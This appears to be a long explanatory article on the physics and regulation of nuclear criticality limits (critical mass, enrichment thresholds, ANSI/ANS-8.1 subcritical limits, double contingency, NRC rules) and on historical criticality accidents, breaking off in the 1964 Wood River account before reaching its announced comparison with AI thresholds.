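# Quantity, enrichment and criticality limits for nuclear material, and the search for equivalent AI thresholds

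## Chain reactions, critical mass and enrichment

Much of nuclear regulation, which includes the treaties, laws and technical standards for uranium, plutonium and the plants that handle them, rests on a few fixed numbers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, plans its inspections around quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Uranium falls into one legal class below 20 percent uranium-235 and another at 20 percent or above. Fuel factories limit the diameter of a tank, or the mass of powder at a workstation, to prevent accidental chain reactions. Since 2023, lawmakers and AI companies have set thresholds on the computation used to train a model or on what the model can do. Writers on AI policy have treated the nuclear limits sometimes as a pattern to follow and sometimes as a contrast. How much of any nuclear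 limit comes from nature is partly a question of physics, and answering that part takes fairly little physics.

### Fission and the multiplication of neutrons

An atom's nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. All atoms of an element have the same number of protons, but its isotopes have different numbers of neutrons. The number in a name such as uranium-235 is the total of protons and neutrons. A few heavy isotopes are fissile, meaning that even a slow neutron can split the nucleus. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) lists uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as the two most important fissile isotopes for both power stations and weapons. Uranium-235 occurs in nature, but plutonium-239 hardly does, and reactors make it when the much more common uranium-238 absorbs neutrons.

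Whether a chain reaction keeps going is a matter of bookkeeping. Each neutron has one of three fates: it causes another fission, some nucleus absorbs it without splitting, or it escapes through the surface. The number that sums up the account is k-effective, usually just k: the average number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Clayton (2010), in *Anomalies of Nuclear Criticality, Revision 6*, a collection of surprising cases from the Pacific Northwest Laboratory in the United States, gives the arithmetic. If the first generation has $N_1$ neutrons, generation $n$ has

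$$N_n = N_1 k^{\,n-1}$$

Small differences in k therefore compound like interest. Here is what happens to 1,000 neutrons at three values of k:

| Generations elapsed | k = 0.95 | k = 1.00 | k = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 599 | 1,000 | 1,629 |
| 50 | 77 | 1,000 | 11,467 |
| 100 | 6 | 1,000 | 131,501 |

A system is subcritical when its neutron multiplication factor is below 1, and every chain reaction in it eventually dies out. It is critical when the factor is exactly 1, and the neutron population holds steady, as in a reactor running at constant power. It is supercritical when the factor is above 1, and the neutron population grows.

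A real uranium system would be out of control well before k reached 1.05. Most fission neutrons appear at once, but a small fraction emerge later, from the decay of the fragments. As long as the chain reaction needs these delayed neutrons to sustain itself, it grows slowly enough for operators to control, and reactors depend on this. According to Clayton, uranium no longer needs them once k reaches about 1.007. Past that point, each generation lasts at most a ten-thousandth of a second, so the hundred generations in the table would take at most a hundredth of a second.

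The *Nuclear Criticality Safety Guide* (Pruvost and Paxton, 1996), a Los Alamos handbook for people new to criticality safety, explains that the growth soon stops because the released energy changes whatever made the system critical, and k drops below 1 again. In a factory, the result is a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, though damage to equipment is usually a minor concern.

An engineer can estimate only roughly from k how much more material a system could take before going critical, and two tanks with the same k can have quite different margins. Near the critical point, Pruvost and Paxton write, a 1 percent change in k corresponds to a change in critical mass of about 3 percent for plutonium and highly enriched uranium over most densities, but about 6 percent for solutions of uranium at 10 percent enrichment. The relation gets worse further from the critical point. Clayton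 reports calculations for bare spheres of uranium-235 and water, each holding exactly half of its critical volume, in which k ranged from about 0.75 to about 0.96 depending on the concentration.

### What critical mass depends on

Critical mass is the smallest amount of a fissile material that sustains a chain reaction in a given shape, density and surroundings. The second half of that definition carries most of the weight, and a second formula from Clayton shows why:

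$$k = k_\infty P$$

Here $k_\infty$ is the value k would have in an infinite amount of the material, where no neutron could escape, and $P$ is the fraction of neutrons that do not escape from a finite piece. $k_\infty$ depends on the material's composition, while $P$ depends mostly on the piece's size, shape and surroundings.

A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because neutrons arise throughout its volume but leave through its surface. Doubling the width of a sphere increases its volume eightfold but its surface area only fourfold. At some size $P$ has risen enough to bring k to 1, and the mass at that size is the critical mass.

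Shape also affects how many neutrons escape. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, so it needs the least material to sustain a chain reaction, which makes it the worst shape for a storage tank. More neutrons escape if the same solution is held in a long, thin cylinder or a shallow slab. A narrow enough cylinder stays subcritical at any length, provided conditions match those the engineers assumed when they calculated its diameter.

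Lower density usually means a higher critical mass, because neutrons pass more easily between nuclei that are further apart. Pruvost and Paxton give the example of plutonium metal, which has a far higher critical mass as filings or chips than as a solid sphere.

Surrounding material matters because it can bounce some escaping neutrons back into the lump. Physicists call such material a reflector, and water, concrete and metal all act as one. A second container of fissile material nearby has a related effect, since each container sends neutrons into the other. Pruvost and Paxton therefore say that a row of containers, each safe when alone, must be assessed as a whole. They give two examples of why intuition is unreliable here. Flooding a tightly packed subcritical array with water may make it critical. Draining a flooded array of larger, more widely spaced units may also make it critical,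 because the water between them had been absorbing neutrons.

Water mixed into the fissile material itself has the largest effect, because it contains a lot of hydrogen, which slows neutrons down. Neutrons leave a fission fast, and a fast neutron is rather unlikely to react with the next nucleus it meets. The usual measure of this likelihood is the cross section, the effective target area of a nucleus. Clayton gives the absorption cross section of uranium-235 as about 1.3 units for a neutron at typical fission energy and 681 units for a slow one, some 500 times larger. Hydrogen is good at slowing neutrons because its nucleus has nearly the same mass as a neutron and takes up much of the energy in a collision.

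Clayton traces how the critical mass of plutonium-239 changes as water is added, from solid metal to dilute solution. A little water at first raises the critical mass, because it spreads the plutonium out before it slows the neutrons enough to compensate. The critical mass peaks at about four hydrogen atoms per plutonium atom, then falls to a minimum of roughly 530 grams for a sphere of solution surrounded by water, at about 32 grams of plutonium per litre. That is about a tenth of what solid metal requires in the same surroundings, and the solution would fill about 17 litres. With still more water, the hydrogen begins to absorb too many neutrons, and below about 7 grams per litre no quantity of solution is critical.

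Pruvost and Paxton give critical masses for fissile materials in general that range from a few hundred grams, through a few tens of kilograms, to unlimited quantities. The critical mass of plutonium alone covers much of that range, so a figure for it means little unless the conditions are stated.

### The critical mass of uranium at different enrichments

To compare materials, physicists use the critical mass of a solid metal sphere at normal density with nothing around it. *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, lists critical masses of 10 kilograms for plutonium-239 and 48 kilograms for uranium-235. The plutonium figure is for the densest crystal form of the metal; a less dense form takes about 60 percent more. These reference values do not show how much material a weapon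 contains.

Uranium in practice always contains some uranium-238, so pure uranium-235 is a limiting case. Enrichment is the percentage of uranium-235 in the mixture. Uranium below 20 percent is low-enriched (LEU), and uranium at 20 percent or above is highly enriched (HEU), a boundary regulators settled on decades ago. Adding uranium-238 raises the critical mass because it absorbs some neutrons and slows others while contributing few fissions. *Definition of Weapons-Usable Uranium-233* (Forsberg, Hopper and colleagues, 1998), a report from Oak Ridge and the two US weapons laboratories, gives computed values for bare spheres. The last column below is simple multiplication.

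| Enrichment (percent) | Critical mass of uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 in it (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 90 | 58 | 53 |
| 60 | 114 | 68 |
| 30 | 366 | 110 |
| 25 | 505 | 126 |
| 20 | 746 | 149 |
| 15 | 1,335 | 200 |
| 10 | 3,662 | 366 |
| 5.4 | infinite | infinite |

The critical mass of highly enriched uranium (HEU) ranges from about 50 to about 750 kilograms. Uranium enriched to 90 percent, the usual meaning of "weapon-grade", is near the bottom of that range.

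Critical mass rises steeply as enrichment falls, both above and below 20 percent. Reducing enrichment from 30 to 25 percent raises the critical mass by 38 percent. The step from 25 to 20 percent raises it by 48 percent, the step from 20 to 15 by 79 percent, and the step from 15 to 10 nearly triples it. The increase grows with each step, and nothing in the sequence singles out 20 percent. A regulator with only this table could have defended 25 or 15 percent on much the same grounds.

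The table has one real break, at the bottom, which the formula $k = k_\infty P$ explains. Dilution with uranium-238 lowers $k_\infty$, so a larger share of the neutrons has to stay inside for k to reach 1, and that takes a larger sphere. When $k_\infty$ itself falls to 1, no neutrons can escape if k is to reach 1, so the required size is infinite. Forsberg and colleagues put the enrichment at which this happens at 5.4 percent. Below it, any amount of the metal would be subcritical.

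The physical cut-off depends on the conditions, so no single cut-off applies to all uranium. The 5.4 percent boundary is for dry metal, in which the neutrons remain fast. For uranium mixed evenly with water, Clayton gives a limit of 1.035 percent, based on measurements. Reactors that slow the neutrons with graphite or heavy water (water with a heavier form of hydrogen, which absorbs few neutrons) can run on natural uranium, with no enrichment.

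### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium contains 0.72 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes react in almost the same way chemically, so enrichment plants rely on their 1.3 percent difference in mass. The plants first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Older plants then forced the gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more readily. Newer ones spin it in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift outward. A single barrier or centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands in a cascade, with each stage passing slightly richer gas to the next. Every plant produces both enriched uranium and a larger stream of depleted uranium.

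Separative work is the standard measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium. It depends on how much uranium the plant processes and on the enrichment levels of the feed, the product and the leftovers. Engineers use separative work units to state the capacity of a centrifuge, or the work needed to produce a batch of fuel, independently of the machinery. Separative work is not a quantity of energy, so two plants can do the same amount of it with very different amounts of electricity. According to the National Research Council, centrifuge plants use 20 to 30 times less power than plants with porous barriers.

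Much of the separative work needed to make weapon-grade uranium comes early in enrichment, and this causes regulators more trouble than any other feature of separative work. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. The National Research Council's *Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a chapter of the same study, puts this fuel "more than half way" to the 90 percent of weapon-grade material in terms of effort, even though its enrichment is much closer to that of natural uranium.

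Natural uranium contains about 138 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 4 percent enrichment there are 24, at 20 percent there are 4, and at 90 percent there is only about one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. A plant that has reached 4 percent has therefore removed more than four-fifths of the uranium-238, and every later stage handles much less gas. The laws set their limits as percentages of uranium-235, which almost completely obscure how much of the uranium-238 is removed at low enrichment.

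Lowering uranium's enrichment is far easier than raising it. Anyone who holds HEU can blend it with natural uranium to make LEU, which the Union of Concerned Scientists notes can serve as ordinary reactor fuel. Reversing this requires an enrichment plant. In practice, plutonium cannot be diluted to comparable effect. It is a different element from the uranium around it in used fuel, so chemical methods can extract it, and almost any mixture of its isotopes counts as weapon-usable. Plutonium therefore has kilogram limits but no equivalent of the 20 percent enrichment line.

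### Limits on amount, composition and arrangement

Regulators have set limits on the quantity, composition and arrangement of nuclear material. The differences matter because exceeding each kind of limit requires something different.

A limit on amount applies to the total material in the accounts, wherever it is held. Four kilograms of plutonium in one building and four in another count as eight, even if they are never brought together. The IAEA's significant quantities are limits of this kind, and the agency warns readers not to confuse them with critical masses. Someone can exceed such a limit by collecting small pieces over years, and an inspector can miss it through many small weighing errors.

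Enrichment limits apply to the material's composition, regardless of how much there is or how it is positioned. Raising material above a limit requires access to an enrichment plant, so it is hard to do by accident, although a plant that already has the machines may only need to reconnect them.

Limits on arrangement cover the width of a vessel, the spacing of containers and the presence of water. A worker can exceed one in seconds, without adding or enriching any material, by pouring a solution from a narrow bottle into a round basin. The limits that factories set in kilograms are also limits on arrangement, because each applies to one place under stated conditions, and the room next door may safely hold the same amount.

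All of these limits can draw on physics, but only some are near a natural boundary. One such boundary is k = 1, below which chain reactions die out and above which they grow. Factory limits are set at a chosen distance from it. For bare, dry uranium metal, 5.4 percent enrichment is also a natural boundary. The 20 percent line was drawn at a point where physical properties change gradually with enrichment.

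Forsberg and colleagues calculated an equivalent of the 20 percent rule for uranium-233, a fissile isotope that reactors make from thorium. They took the existing rule as given and looked for the mixture of uranium-233 and uranium-238 that behaves like uranium enriched to 20 percent uranium-235. A bare sphere with 12 percent uranium-233 has about the same critical mass, some 750 kilograms. Two laboratories, using different computer codes, also compared k for 70-kilogram spheres and got equivalents of 11.5 and 11.4 percent. Forsberg and colleagues proposed 12 percent, which several countries already used. The calculations fixed the relation between the two limits to within a percentage point, but not how high either should be. They concede that "weapons physics does not create a clear defining line", and the 20 percent limit they started from was a technical and political judgement.

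## How factories keep nuclear material subcritical, 1945 to today

In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, measured critical masses because they could not calculate them reliably enough. They brought fissile metal and reflecting material together by hand, a piece at a time, while a counter registered the neutrons. The count climbed as the assembly approached the critical point, k = 1, and the experimenter had to stop before reaching it.

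On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking reflecting blocks around a ball of plutonium when the counter showed that one more block would make the assembly supercritical. As he pulled the block away, he dropped it onto the stack. He died within a month. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same plutonium, using a screwdriver to hold a reflecting shell partly open. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin died nine days later, and the seven other people in the room survived. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a joint American and Russian catalogue, lists both among accidents in experiments, separately from those in factories.

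After Slotin's death the laboratory ended assembly by hand, and operators ran later experiments by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away. Distance offers little protection in a factory, where people have to work beside the tanks, so factories needed numerical limits that workers could safely reach.

### The standard and its limits

American laboratories pooled their measurements in handbooks during the 1950s, and in 1964 a committee turned the practice into a national standard, now called ANSI/ANS-8.1 after the American National Standards Institute and the American Nuclear Society. A 1969 revision added the numerical limits, according to the foreword of ANSI/ANS's *Criticality Safety in Operations with Fissionable Material Outside Reactors* (1998). The 1983 edition added limits for low-enriched uranium, and the numbers have changed little since.

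The simplest entries are single-parameter limits. Each is a value of one quantity that keeps a solution subcritical whatever the other quantities are. These are the limits for two common solutions, as reprinted by Bowen and Greene (2021), in *Verification of Subcritical Limits in ANSI/ANS-8.1-2014*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory:

| Controlled quantity | Uranium-235 (as uranyl fluoride) | Plutonium-239 (as plutonium nitrate) |
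|---|---|---|
| Mass of the fissile isotope | 0.76 kg | 0.48 kg |
| Diameter of a cylinder of any length | 13.7 cm | 15.4 cm |
| Thickness of a slab of any area | 4.4 cm | 5.5 cm |
| Volume of solution | 5.5 litres | 7.3 litres |
| Concentration | 11.6 g per litre | 7.3 g per litre |

A plant only has to stay within the limit in one row of the table. A column 13 centimetres across can safely hold uranyl fluoride solution at any concentration and to any height, and a tank of any shape can safely hold 700 grams of dissolved uranium-235. The limits apply only if the solution is uniform, nothing around the vessel reflects neutrons better than a thick layer of water, and other fissile material is too far away to matter. Plutonium has a lower mass limit than uranium-235 but a larger diameter limit, so neither material is more dangerous in every respect.

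Most of the limits are a few percent below a boundary that physicists had measured or calculated. Clayton's minimum critical mass for plutonium in solution was about 530 grams, and the limit is 480. Uranium mixed evenly with water cannot go critical below 1.035 percent enrichment, and the standard's limit for uranium oxides is 0.96 percent. For dry uranium metal, the calculated boundary was 5.4 percent, and the limit is 5.0. However, the plutonium concentration limit of 7.3 grams per litre has no obvious margin, because Clayton put the boundary for plutonium in water at about 7.

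The limits are much higher for low-enriched uranium. At 5 percent enrichment, the limit for uranyl fluoride rises to 1.64 kilograms of uranium-235, or a cylinder 26.6 centimetres across, and at 2 percent to 8 kilograms or 63 centimetres. A plant that uses these higher limits must also keep more highly enriched material out of its pipes.

Bowen and Greene recalculated the old limits with a computer code that follows simulated neutrons one by one until each causes a fission, escapes or is absorbed. For each limit they ran 57 calculations with the vessel surrounded by 30 centimetres of water, varying its size so that k ranged from about 0.94 to 1.01. They fitted a straight line to the results and read off the size at which k was 0.98, the value on which the original limits seem to be based. Of 152 recalculated limits, 95 were looser than the printed figure and 57 were tighter. Just over half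 differed from it by less than 1 percent in k. The largest gaps were for dry oxides and uranium-233, and for the oxides the printed limits are stricter than they need to be. The diameter limit for the uranyl fluoride cylinder should perhaps be a millimetre smaller. The recalculated plutonium concentration limit was 7.0 grams per litre, which strengthens the suspicion that 7.3 is too high.

Bowen and Greene did the work because American regulators were reluctant to endorse the subcritical limits. Committees had agreed on the limits by combining 1960s calculations with the available experiments, sometimes adding a little extra caution, and the published explanations left the exact basis unclear. Greene reports in *Comparison Calculations of Subcritical Limits in ANSI/ANS-8.1* (2025) that the standard's working group is reviewing the limits and considering new ones for uranium compounds up to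 20 percent enrichment.

### Geometry, mass, moderation, absorbers and spacing

Plants have five main ways to stay subcritical, and they usually combine several.

Geometry control means using narrow or shallow vessels. Under mass control, workers weigh each batch and keep a running total for each workstation. Moderation control keeps out water and other materials that slow neutrons, for instance by handling powder in an airtight box filled with dry nitrogen. Absorbers capture neutrons without fission. Some large tanks are packed with small glass rings containing boron, an absorber, and the solution fills the gaps between them. Spacing keeps containers apart, often with a rigid frame around each one, known in the industry as a birdcage.

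In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses privately run fuel plants. Its staff wrote in *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005) that they prefer plants to control criticality with hardware rather than instructions, and with hardware that works just by being in place rather than hardware that has to switch on. They also want plants to rely on geometry wherever practicable.

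Designers prefer to control criticality through geometry because it relies less on operators. A mass limit depends on every weighing and every logbook entry for as long as the plant runs. A narrow steel column works at any concentration, even if an operator misreads a label. The column can bulge, corrode or leak, but these failures mostly happen slowly and an inspector can look for them. Designers put a wide, shallow basin underneath so that any leak collects safely.

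Preventing criticality by using narrow vessels takes a lot of space. A column 13.7 centimetres across holds less than 15 litres per metre of height, so storing 1,000 litres of highly enriched solution would take about 68 metres of column. Plants therefore still use large tanks for dilute liquids and waste, and have to prevent criticality in those tanks by other means.

### How engineers set an upper limit on k-effective

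Much of a real plant does not fit the standard's simple shapes, so engineers calculate k for the actual arrangement. The highest calculated k that the plant's licence allows is called the upper subcritical limit. It has to be lower than 1 because the computer code can be wrong, and engineers work out the margin in stages.

Suppose a plant wants to store highly enriched uranyl fluoride solution in tall columns. An engineer first collects benchmark experiments, which are carefully documented assemblies that laboratories brought to criticality. The assemblies should resemble the columns in enrichment, concentration and surroundings. Each one was critical, so its true k was 1, and a perfect code would calculate exactly that.

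The code's results will be slightly off. Suppose they average 0.996 over 40 experiments, when the correct value is 1. (The code's figures in this example are invented but realistic.) The average error, here −0.004, is the bias. If a code's average is above 1, engineers normally set the bias to zero rather than use it to justify a higher limit.

The individual results also scatter around their average, and the original measurements had errors of their own. A statistical allowance for both might come to 0.007. Finally the engineer subtracts an administrative margin, often 0.05, for errors that the comparison could not reveal. With $b$ for the bias, $u$ for its uncertainty and $m$ for the administrative margin, the upper subcritical limit (USL) is

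$$\text{USL} = 1 + b - u - m = 1 - 0.004 - 0.007 - 0.05 = 0.939$$

The engineer now models the columns under the worst conditions that could credibly arise, such as the most reactive concentration and a flooded room. The code follows a finite number of neutrons, so the k it calculates has a small statistical error, perhaps 0.001. The engineer adds twice that error to k, and the sum must not exceed 0.939.

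The standard's cylinder would fail this test. Bowen and Greene calculated a k of 0.980 at a diameter of 13.7 centimetres, and in their results each millimetre changed k by about 0.003. To pass, a column would have to shrink to roughly 12.5 centimetres, and it would hold about a sixth less solution per metre. Both methods are accepted, but they give different limits for the same liquid in the same steel, mainly because the standard uses a total allowance of about 0.02 and the test adds 0.05 to the measured errors.

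### Why the margin is 0.05

The bias and its uncertainty come from data, but the 0.05 is a round number chosen by judgement. The same margin appears in an NRC rule for storing fresh reactor fuel, which requires that k not exceed 0.95, at 95 percent probability and 95 percent confidence, when the racks are full and flooded with pure water. Fuel factories have more freedom to propose their own margin. The NRC's *Justification for Minimum Margin of Subcriticality for Safety* (2006) is draft guidance for the staff who decide whether an applicant has justified its margin.

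Engineers defend the 0.05 margin as an allowance for errors that the benchmarks could not expose, such as a mistake in the nuclear data for a material that few of them contained. The bias and its uncertainty already account for the known errors. For ordinary solutions, codes are typically off by 1 percent or less, so a hidden error of 5 percent would have to be several times larger than the errors anyone has found. The models also assume flooding and the concentrations that most favor criticality, so a vessel in normal operation has a much lower k than the calculation gives. These are good reasons for a margin of about this size, but they could hardly settle whether it should be 0.05 or 0.04.

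A uniform margin in k is convenient for regulators because it applies to every process, but it keeps some materials further from an accident than others. By Pruvost and Paxton's rule of thumb, 5 percent in k corresponds very roughly to 15 percent of the critical mass for plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but 30 percent for solutions at 10 percent enrichment. Clayton's spheres were all at half their critical volume, yet some would have met a 0.95 limit on k and others would have exceeded it.

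The 0.05 margin is hardest to justify where benchmark experiments are scarce. An NRC summary of this problem for uranium enriched above 5 percent singles out mixtures with little hydrogen. Since 2004, a widely used code package has included tools that measure how closely an experiment resembles the planned process. Designers can use them to choose a larger margin when the resemblance is poor.

None of these deductions allows for someone doing the wrong thing. If a worker loads two batches into a box when the calculation assumed one, the result no longer applies, however good the code was.

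### The double contingency principle

ANSI/ANS-8.1 also includes the double contingency principle, which covers mistakes and breakdowns. Under this principle, process designs should have large enough safety factors that a criticality accident is impossible unless at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in process conditions occur.

The NRC guidance defines "unlikely," "independent" and "concurrent." An unlikely change should happen rarely or never in the lifetime of the facility, so an upset that recurs every year does not qualify. Changes are independent if neither causes the other or makes it more probable. They are concurrent if the effect of the first is still present when the second occurs, even if they happen at different times. If a sensor breaks and nobody notices until the following spring, any other change in the meantime is concurrent with that failure.

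When uranium solution is transferred from narrow columns to a large tank, for example, the tank is safe only if the solution contains less than 11.6 grams of uranium-235 per litre, the standard's limit. Someone therefore has to establish the concentration before opening the valve. The verdicts below follow the guidance, though the one for the fourth case comes from applying its general rule on shared causes.

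| Protection before the transfer | Does it satisfy the principle? |
|---|---|
| One operator takes two samples | No. The same person can make the same mistake twice. |
| Two operators each take a sample | Generally no. It is too hard to show that the samples are fully independent. |
| Two operators take samples, the laboratory analyses them by two methods, a supervisor keeps the key to the pump, and a radiation detector in the pipe closes a valve if the concentration is too high | Yes |
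| The same, but the laboratory and the detector both rely on one wrongly prepared calibration solution | No. One error defeats both checks. |

The two samples in the second row do not provide double protection, even though different people take them, because both can be wrong for the same reason. If the liquid in the column has not mixed properly, both operators may draw from the same weak layer.

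Two safeguards protect a plant far better when they fail independently. Suppose a serious sampling error gets through once in 20 years, and the detector also breaks once in 20 years. If technicians test the detector every month, a fault lasts half a month on average, so the detector is not working about 0.2 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, they would coincide about once in 10,000 years, or once in 800 years with a yearly test. Now suppose that one sampling error in ten has a cause, like the bad calibration solution, that also keeps the detector from catching it. The plant should then expect an unprotected transfer about every 200 years, and testing more often with that same solution would not help.

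The principle is about the number of changes in conditions, so a plant cannot satisfy it just by counting devices. One thick-walled vessel can be enough if no credible event would make it bulge or leak and the liquid has no other route into a dangerous shape. Even two devices can be too few if an accident could happen by a third route that bypasses both. The margin before criticality also matters. Under the guidance, a rule that containers on a floor must stand 24 inches apart is acceptable if an accident would require a very large number of them in a heap under water. A similar rule is unacceptable if a few containers 23 inches apart would be enough to cause an accident.

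### Rules and probabilities

ANSI/ANS-8.1 recommends the principle but requires every process to be kept subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions. American law has a similar structure, spread over two sections of the federal regulations that took some years to reconcile.

Section 70.61(b) covers all accidents that could have severe consequences, including a radiation dose to a worker above 100 rem, enough to cause radiation sickness. A plant must make such events "highly unlikely" or reduce their consequences. Alone, this rule would let a plant tolerate a chain reaction if enough concrete shielded workers from it. Section 70.61(d) prevents this by requiring all processes to remain subcritical, with an approved margin, and by making prevention the primary protection. Section 70.64(a)(9) requires the designs of new facilities and new processes to follow the double contingency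 principle. Many older plants have accepted the principle through their licences. For spent fuel, the NRC's *§ 72.124 Criteria for nuclear criticality safety* states the principle in nearly the same words, but specifies that the changes in conditions may be "concurrent or sequential". The IAEA's safety requirements for fuel facilities make double contingency the preferred design approach but do not rule out others.

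The two-part structure of section 70.61 came out of an argument about probability. While the NRC was writing the rule, companies asked it not to class criticality accidents as high-consequence events and not to attach numerical likelihoods to double contingency. The agency moved criticality from paragraph (b) to a separate paragraph. Its staff thought this would satisfy both sides, but the final text left it unclear whether (b) still applied to criticality. In the slides *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements*, Tripp, an NRC engineer, asked whether meeting the double contingency principle makes an accident "highly unlikely".

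Under the 2005 guidance, it does only if the plant formally designates and maintains the controls, the system stays subcritical by an acceptable margin after either failure alone, and the controls are reliable enough to make each failure unlikely. Some older arrangements would not meet these conditions, mostly because they relied on weak instructions to operators.

Supporters of probabilities are right, as the NRC staff themselves said, that the likelihood of an accident is never zero, so some figure is always implied even if nobody writes it down. In the transfer example, the same two safeguards gave once in 10,000 years or once in 800 depending only on the testing schedule, and the word "unlikely" does not distinguish between them. The companies' reluctance is also understandable, because nobody has good data on how often operators at a particular plant mislabel a sample, and common causes,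 which dominate the result, are the hardest thing to estimate. A calculated figure of one in a million could easily be less trustworthy than a requirement to identify two separate things that must go wrong before an accident can happen.

In practice the NRC has mixed qualitative judgment with numerical limits. Its staff judge whether an event is "unlikely" from features they can check, such as redundancy, safety margin and whether heat or corrosion will wear out a control. Numbers have a smaller role. For example, a plant may ignore an earthquake or other external event if a cautious estimate puts its frequency at less than once in a million years.

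### The fuel-cycle rule proposed in June 2026

On 18 June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its rules for fuel plants, in response to a May 2025 presidential order to overhaul its regulations. The proposal, *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, leaves section 70.61(d) and the double contingency clause in section 70.64(a)(9) unchanged. Power Magazine reported that public comments were due by 10 August, and the agency had not issued a final rule by early December.

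The proposal does change several provisions that support the principle. Plants currently have to designate every control they need for compliance as an "item relied on for safety", which brings extra duties to maintain it and report its failure. Under the proposal, a building or frame could be exempt from this designation if its only safety function is to stay standing in an earthquake or other natural event. The owner would still have to keep the structure in good condition and show that it meets accepted engineering standards.

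The exception at the start of section 70.64(a) would also change. A plant can now depart from a design criterion if its safety analysis shows that an item is not relied on for safety or does not otherwise require adherence to the criterion. The new text would keep only the first ground, slightly reworded. On paper, this would give plants a little less room to justify departing from double contingency.

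The proposal would also change the rule on criticality alarms, which warn workers to leave after a chain reaction has begun. Plants need them if their licence allows more than 700 grams of uranium-235 or 450 grams of plutonium, amounts just below the standard's mass limits for solutions. The proposal would waive the alarm where a plant demonstrates that criticality is "not credible based on the laws of physics". The NRC has already granted such exemptions case by case. A plant that handles only uranium of very low enrichment is an obvious candidate. The 2005 guidance accepted 1 percent as low enough, which is between the standard's limit of 0.96 percent for oxides and the measured boundary of 1.035 percent.

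The proposal would affect double contingency most at a handful of new plants. The Department of Energy is authorising pilot lines to make fuel for test reactors, and the proposal would exempt them from the NRC's fuel-plant regulations, including section 70.64, while their work is non-commercial. The department, which has its own criticality requirements, would oversee the lines instead. An owner who later wanted to sell fuel commercially would need an NRC licence and have to show how the department's authorisation, together with any changes to the plant, met the NRC's rules.

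## Criticality accidents from 1953 to Tokaimura in 1999

The first known criticality accident in a factory happened on 15 March 1953 at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium works in the Urals. The plant's limit was 500 grams of plutonium in any one vessel. Two operators used a hose to move solution into a vessel 40 centimetres across. Their plan would have put 624 grams in it, and it also held about 220 grams from an earlier, unrecorded transfer. As one operator disconnected the hose, the solution foamed and grew hot. Neither had training in criticality, so they drew the liquid back out, diluted it and carried on with the shift. The operator who had stood beside the vessel fell ill two days later, prompting the plant to investigate, and eventually lost both legs.

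### The record of 22 accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues list 22 accidents up to 1999 in plants that processed fissile material and never meant to come near a chain reaction. This is how they divide by country and period:

| Country | 1945–1956 | 1957–1965 | 1966–1999 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 1 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| United States | 0 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
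| Japan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 15 | 6 | 9 |

Three of the survivors had limbs amputated. Twenty-one of the accidents involved solutions or slurries, and one involved metal ingots. None involved powder, and none happened in storage or transport. The predominance of solutions is unsurprising, because water greatly lowers the critical mass. Liquids also leak, siphon and overflow, and they take the shape of whatever vessel they enter.

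The accident rate fell about tenfold after the mid-1960s, from 15 accidents in nine years to six in the next 34. McLaughlin and colleagues credit safer vessels, specialists employed to prevent criticality, and the first handbooks and standards. In the Soviet Union, nearly all process vessels had unsafe shapes before the 1953 accident, and plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them by 1968. Most of the accidents happened during the peak years of Cold War production, so part of the decline may reflect less material going through the plants.

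The clean record before 1953 may be incomplete. The Mayak accident was discovered only because a man fell ill, and a weaker accident in a building without alarms could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Y-12 in 1958 and Wood River in 1964

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recovered highly enriched uranium from waste. It stored the uranium solution in vessels 12.7 centimetres across, narrow enough to stay subcritical. In June 1958 workers took three of these vessels apart for an inventory, and on 16 June they were filling them with water to check for leaks. A neighbouring wing had already restarted, and solution from it had been seeping through a valve into one of the vessels since early morning. The previous shift had noticed solution where there should have been none, but nobody recorded it in the operating log.

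When the operators drained the vessels into an ordinary 55-gallon drum, 55 centimetres across, the uranium solution ran out ahead of the water. After about 15 minutes the drum held 56 litres containing 2.1 kilograms of uranium-235. The operator watching it saw yellow-brown fumes, stepped back, and then saw a blue flash. The water that followed at first strengthened the reaction, then diluted the solution until the reaction stopped, about 20 minutes after it began. Eight people received doses of up to 461 rem. None died of acute radiation sickness, and McLaughlin and colleagues think a prompt evacuation saved at least one life.

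The limit on the storage vessels' diameter was sound, but it protected the plant only while the uranium solution stayed in them. Once the solution could reach the drum, safety depended on a single valve and on one shift telling the next what it had seen.

At Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, a new plant recovered highly enriched uranium from scrap. One of its cleaning solvents picked up traces of uranium, which workers washed out by shaking the solvent with sodium carbonate in narrow 11-litre bottles. This was tedious, so on 16 July 1964 a supervisor let an operator use a mixing tank 46 centimetres across, provided the solvent contained no more than 800 parts per million of uranium. Over the following week, two operators each washed 10 to 12 bottles of solvent in the tank. The plant's licence did not cover washing the solvent by any method.

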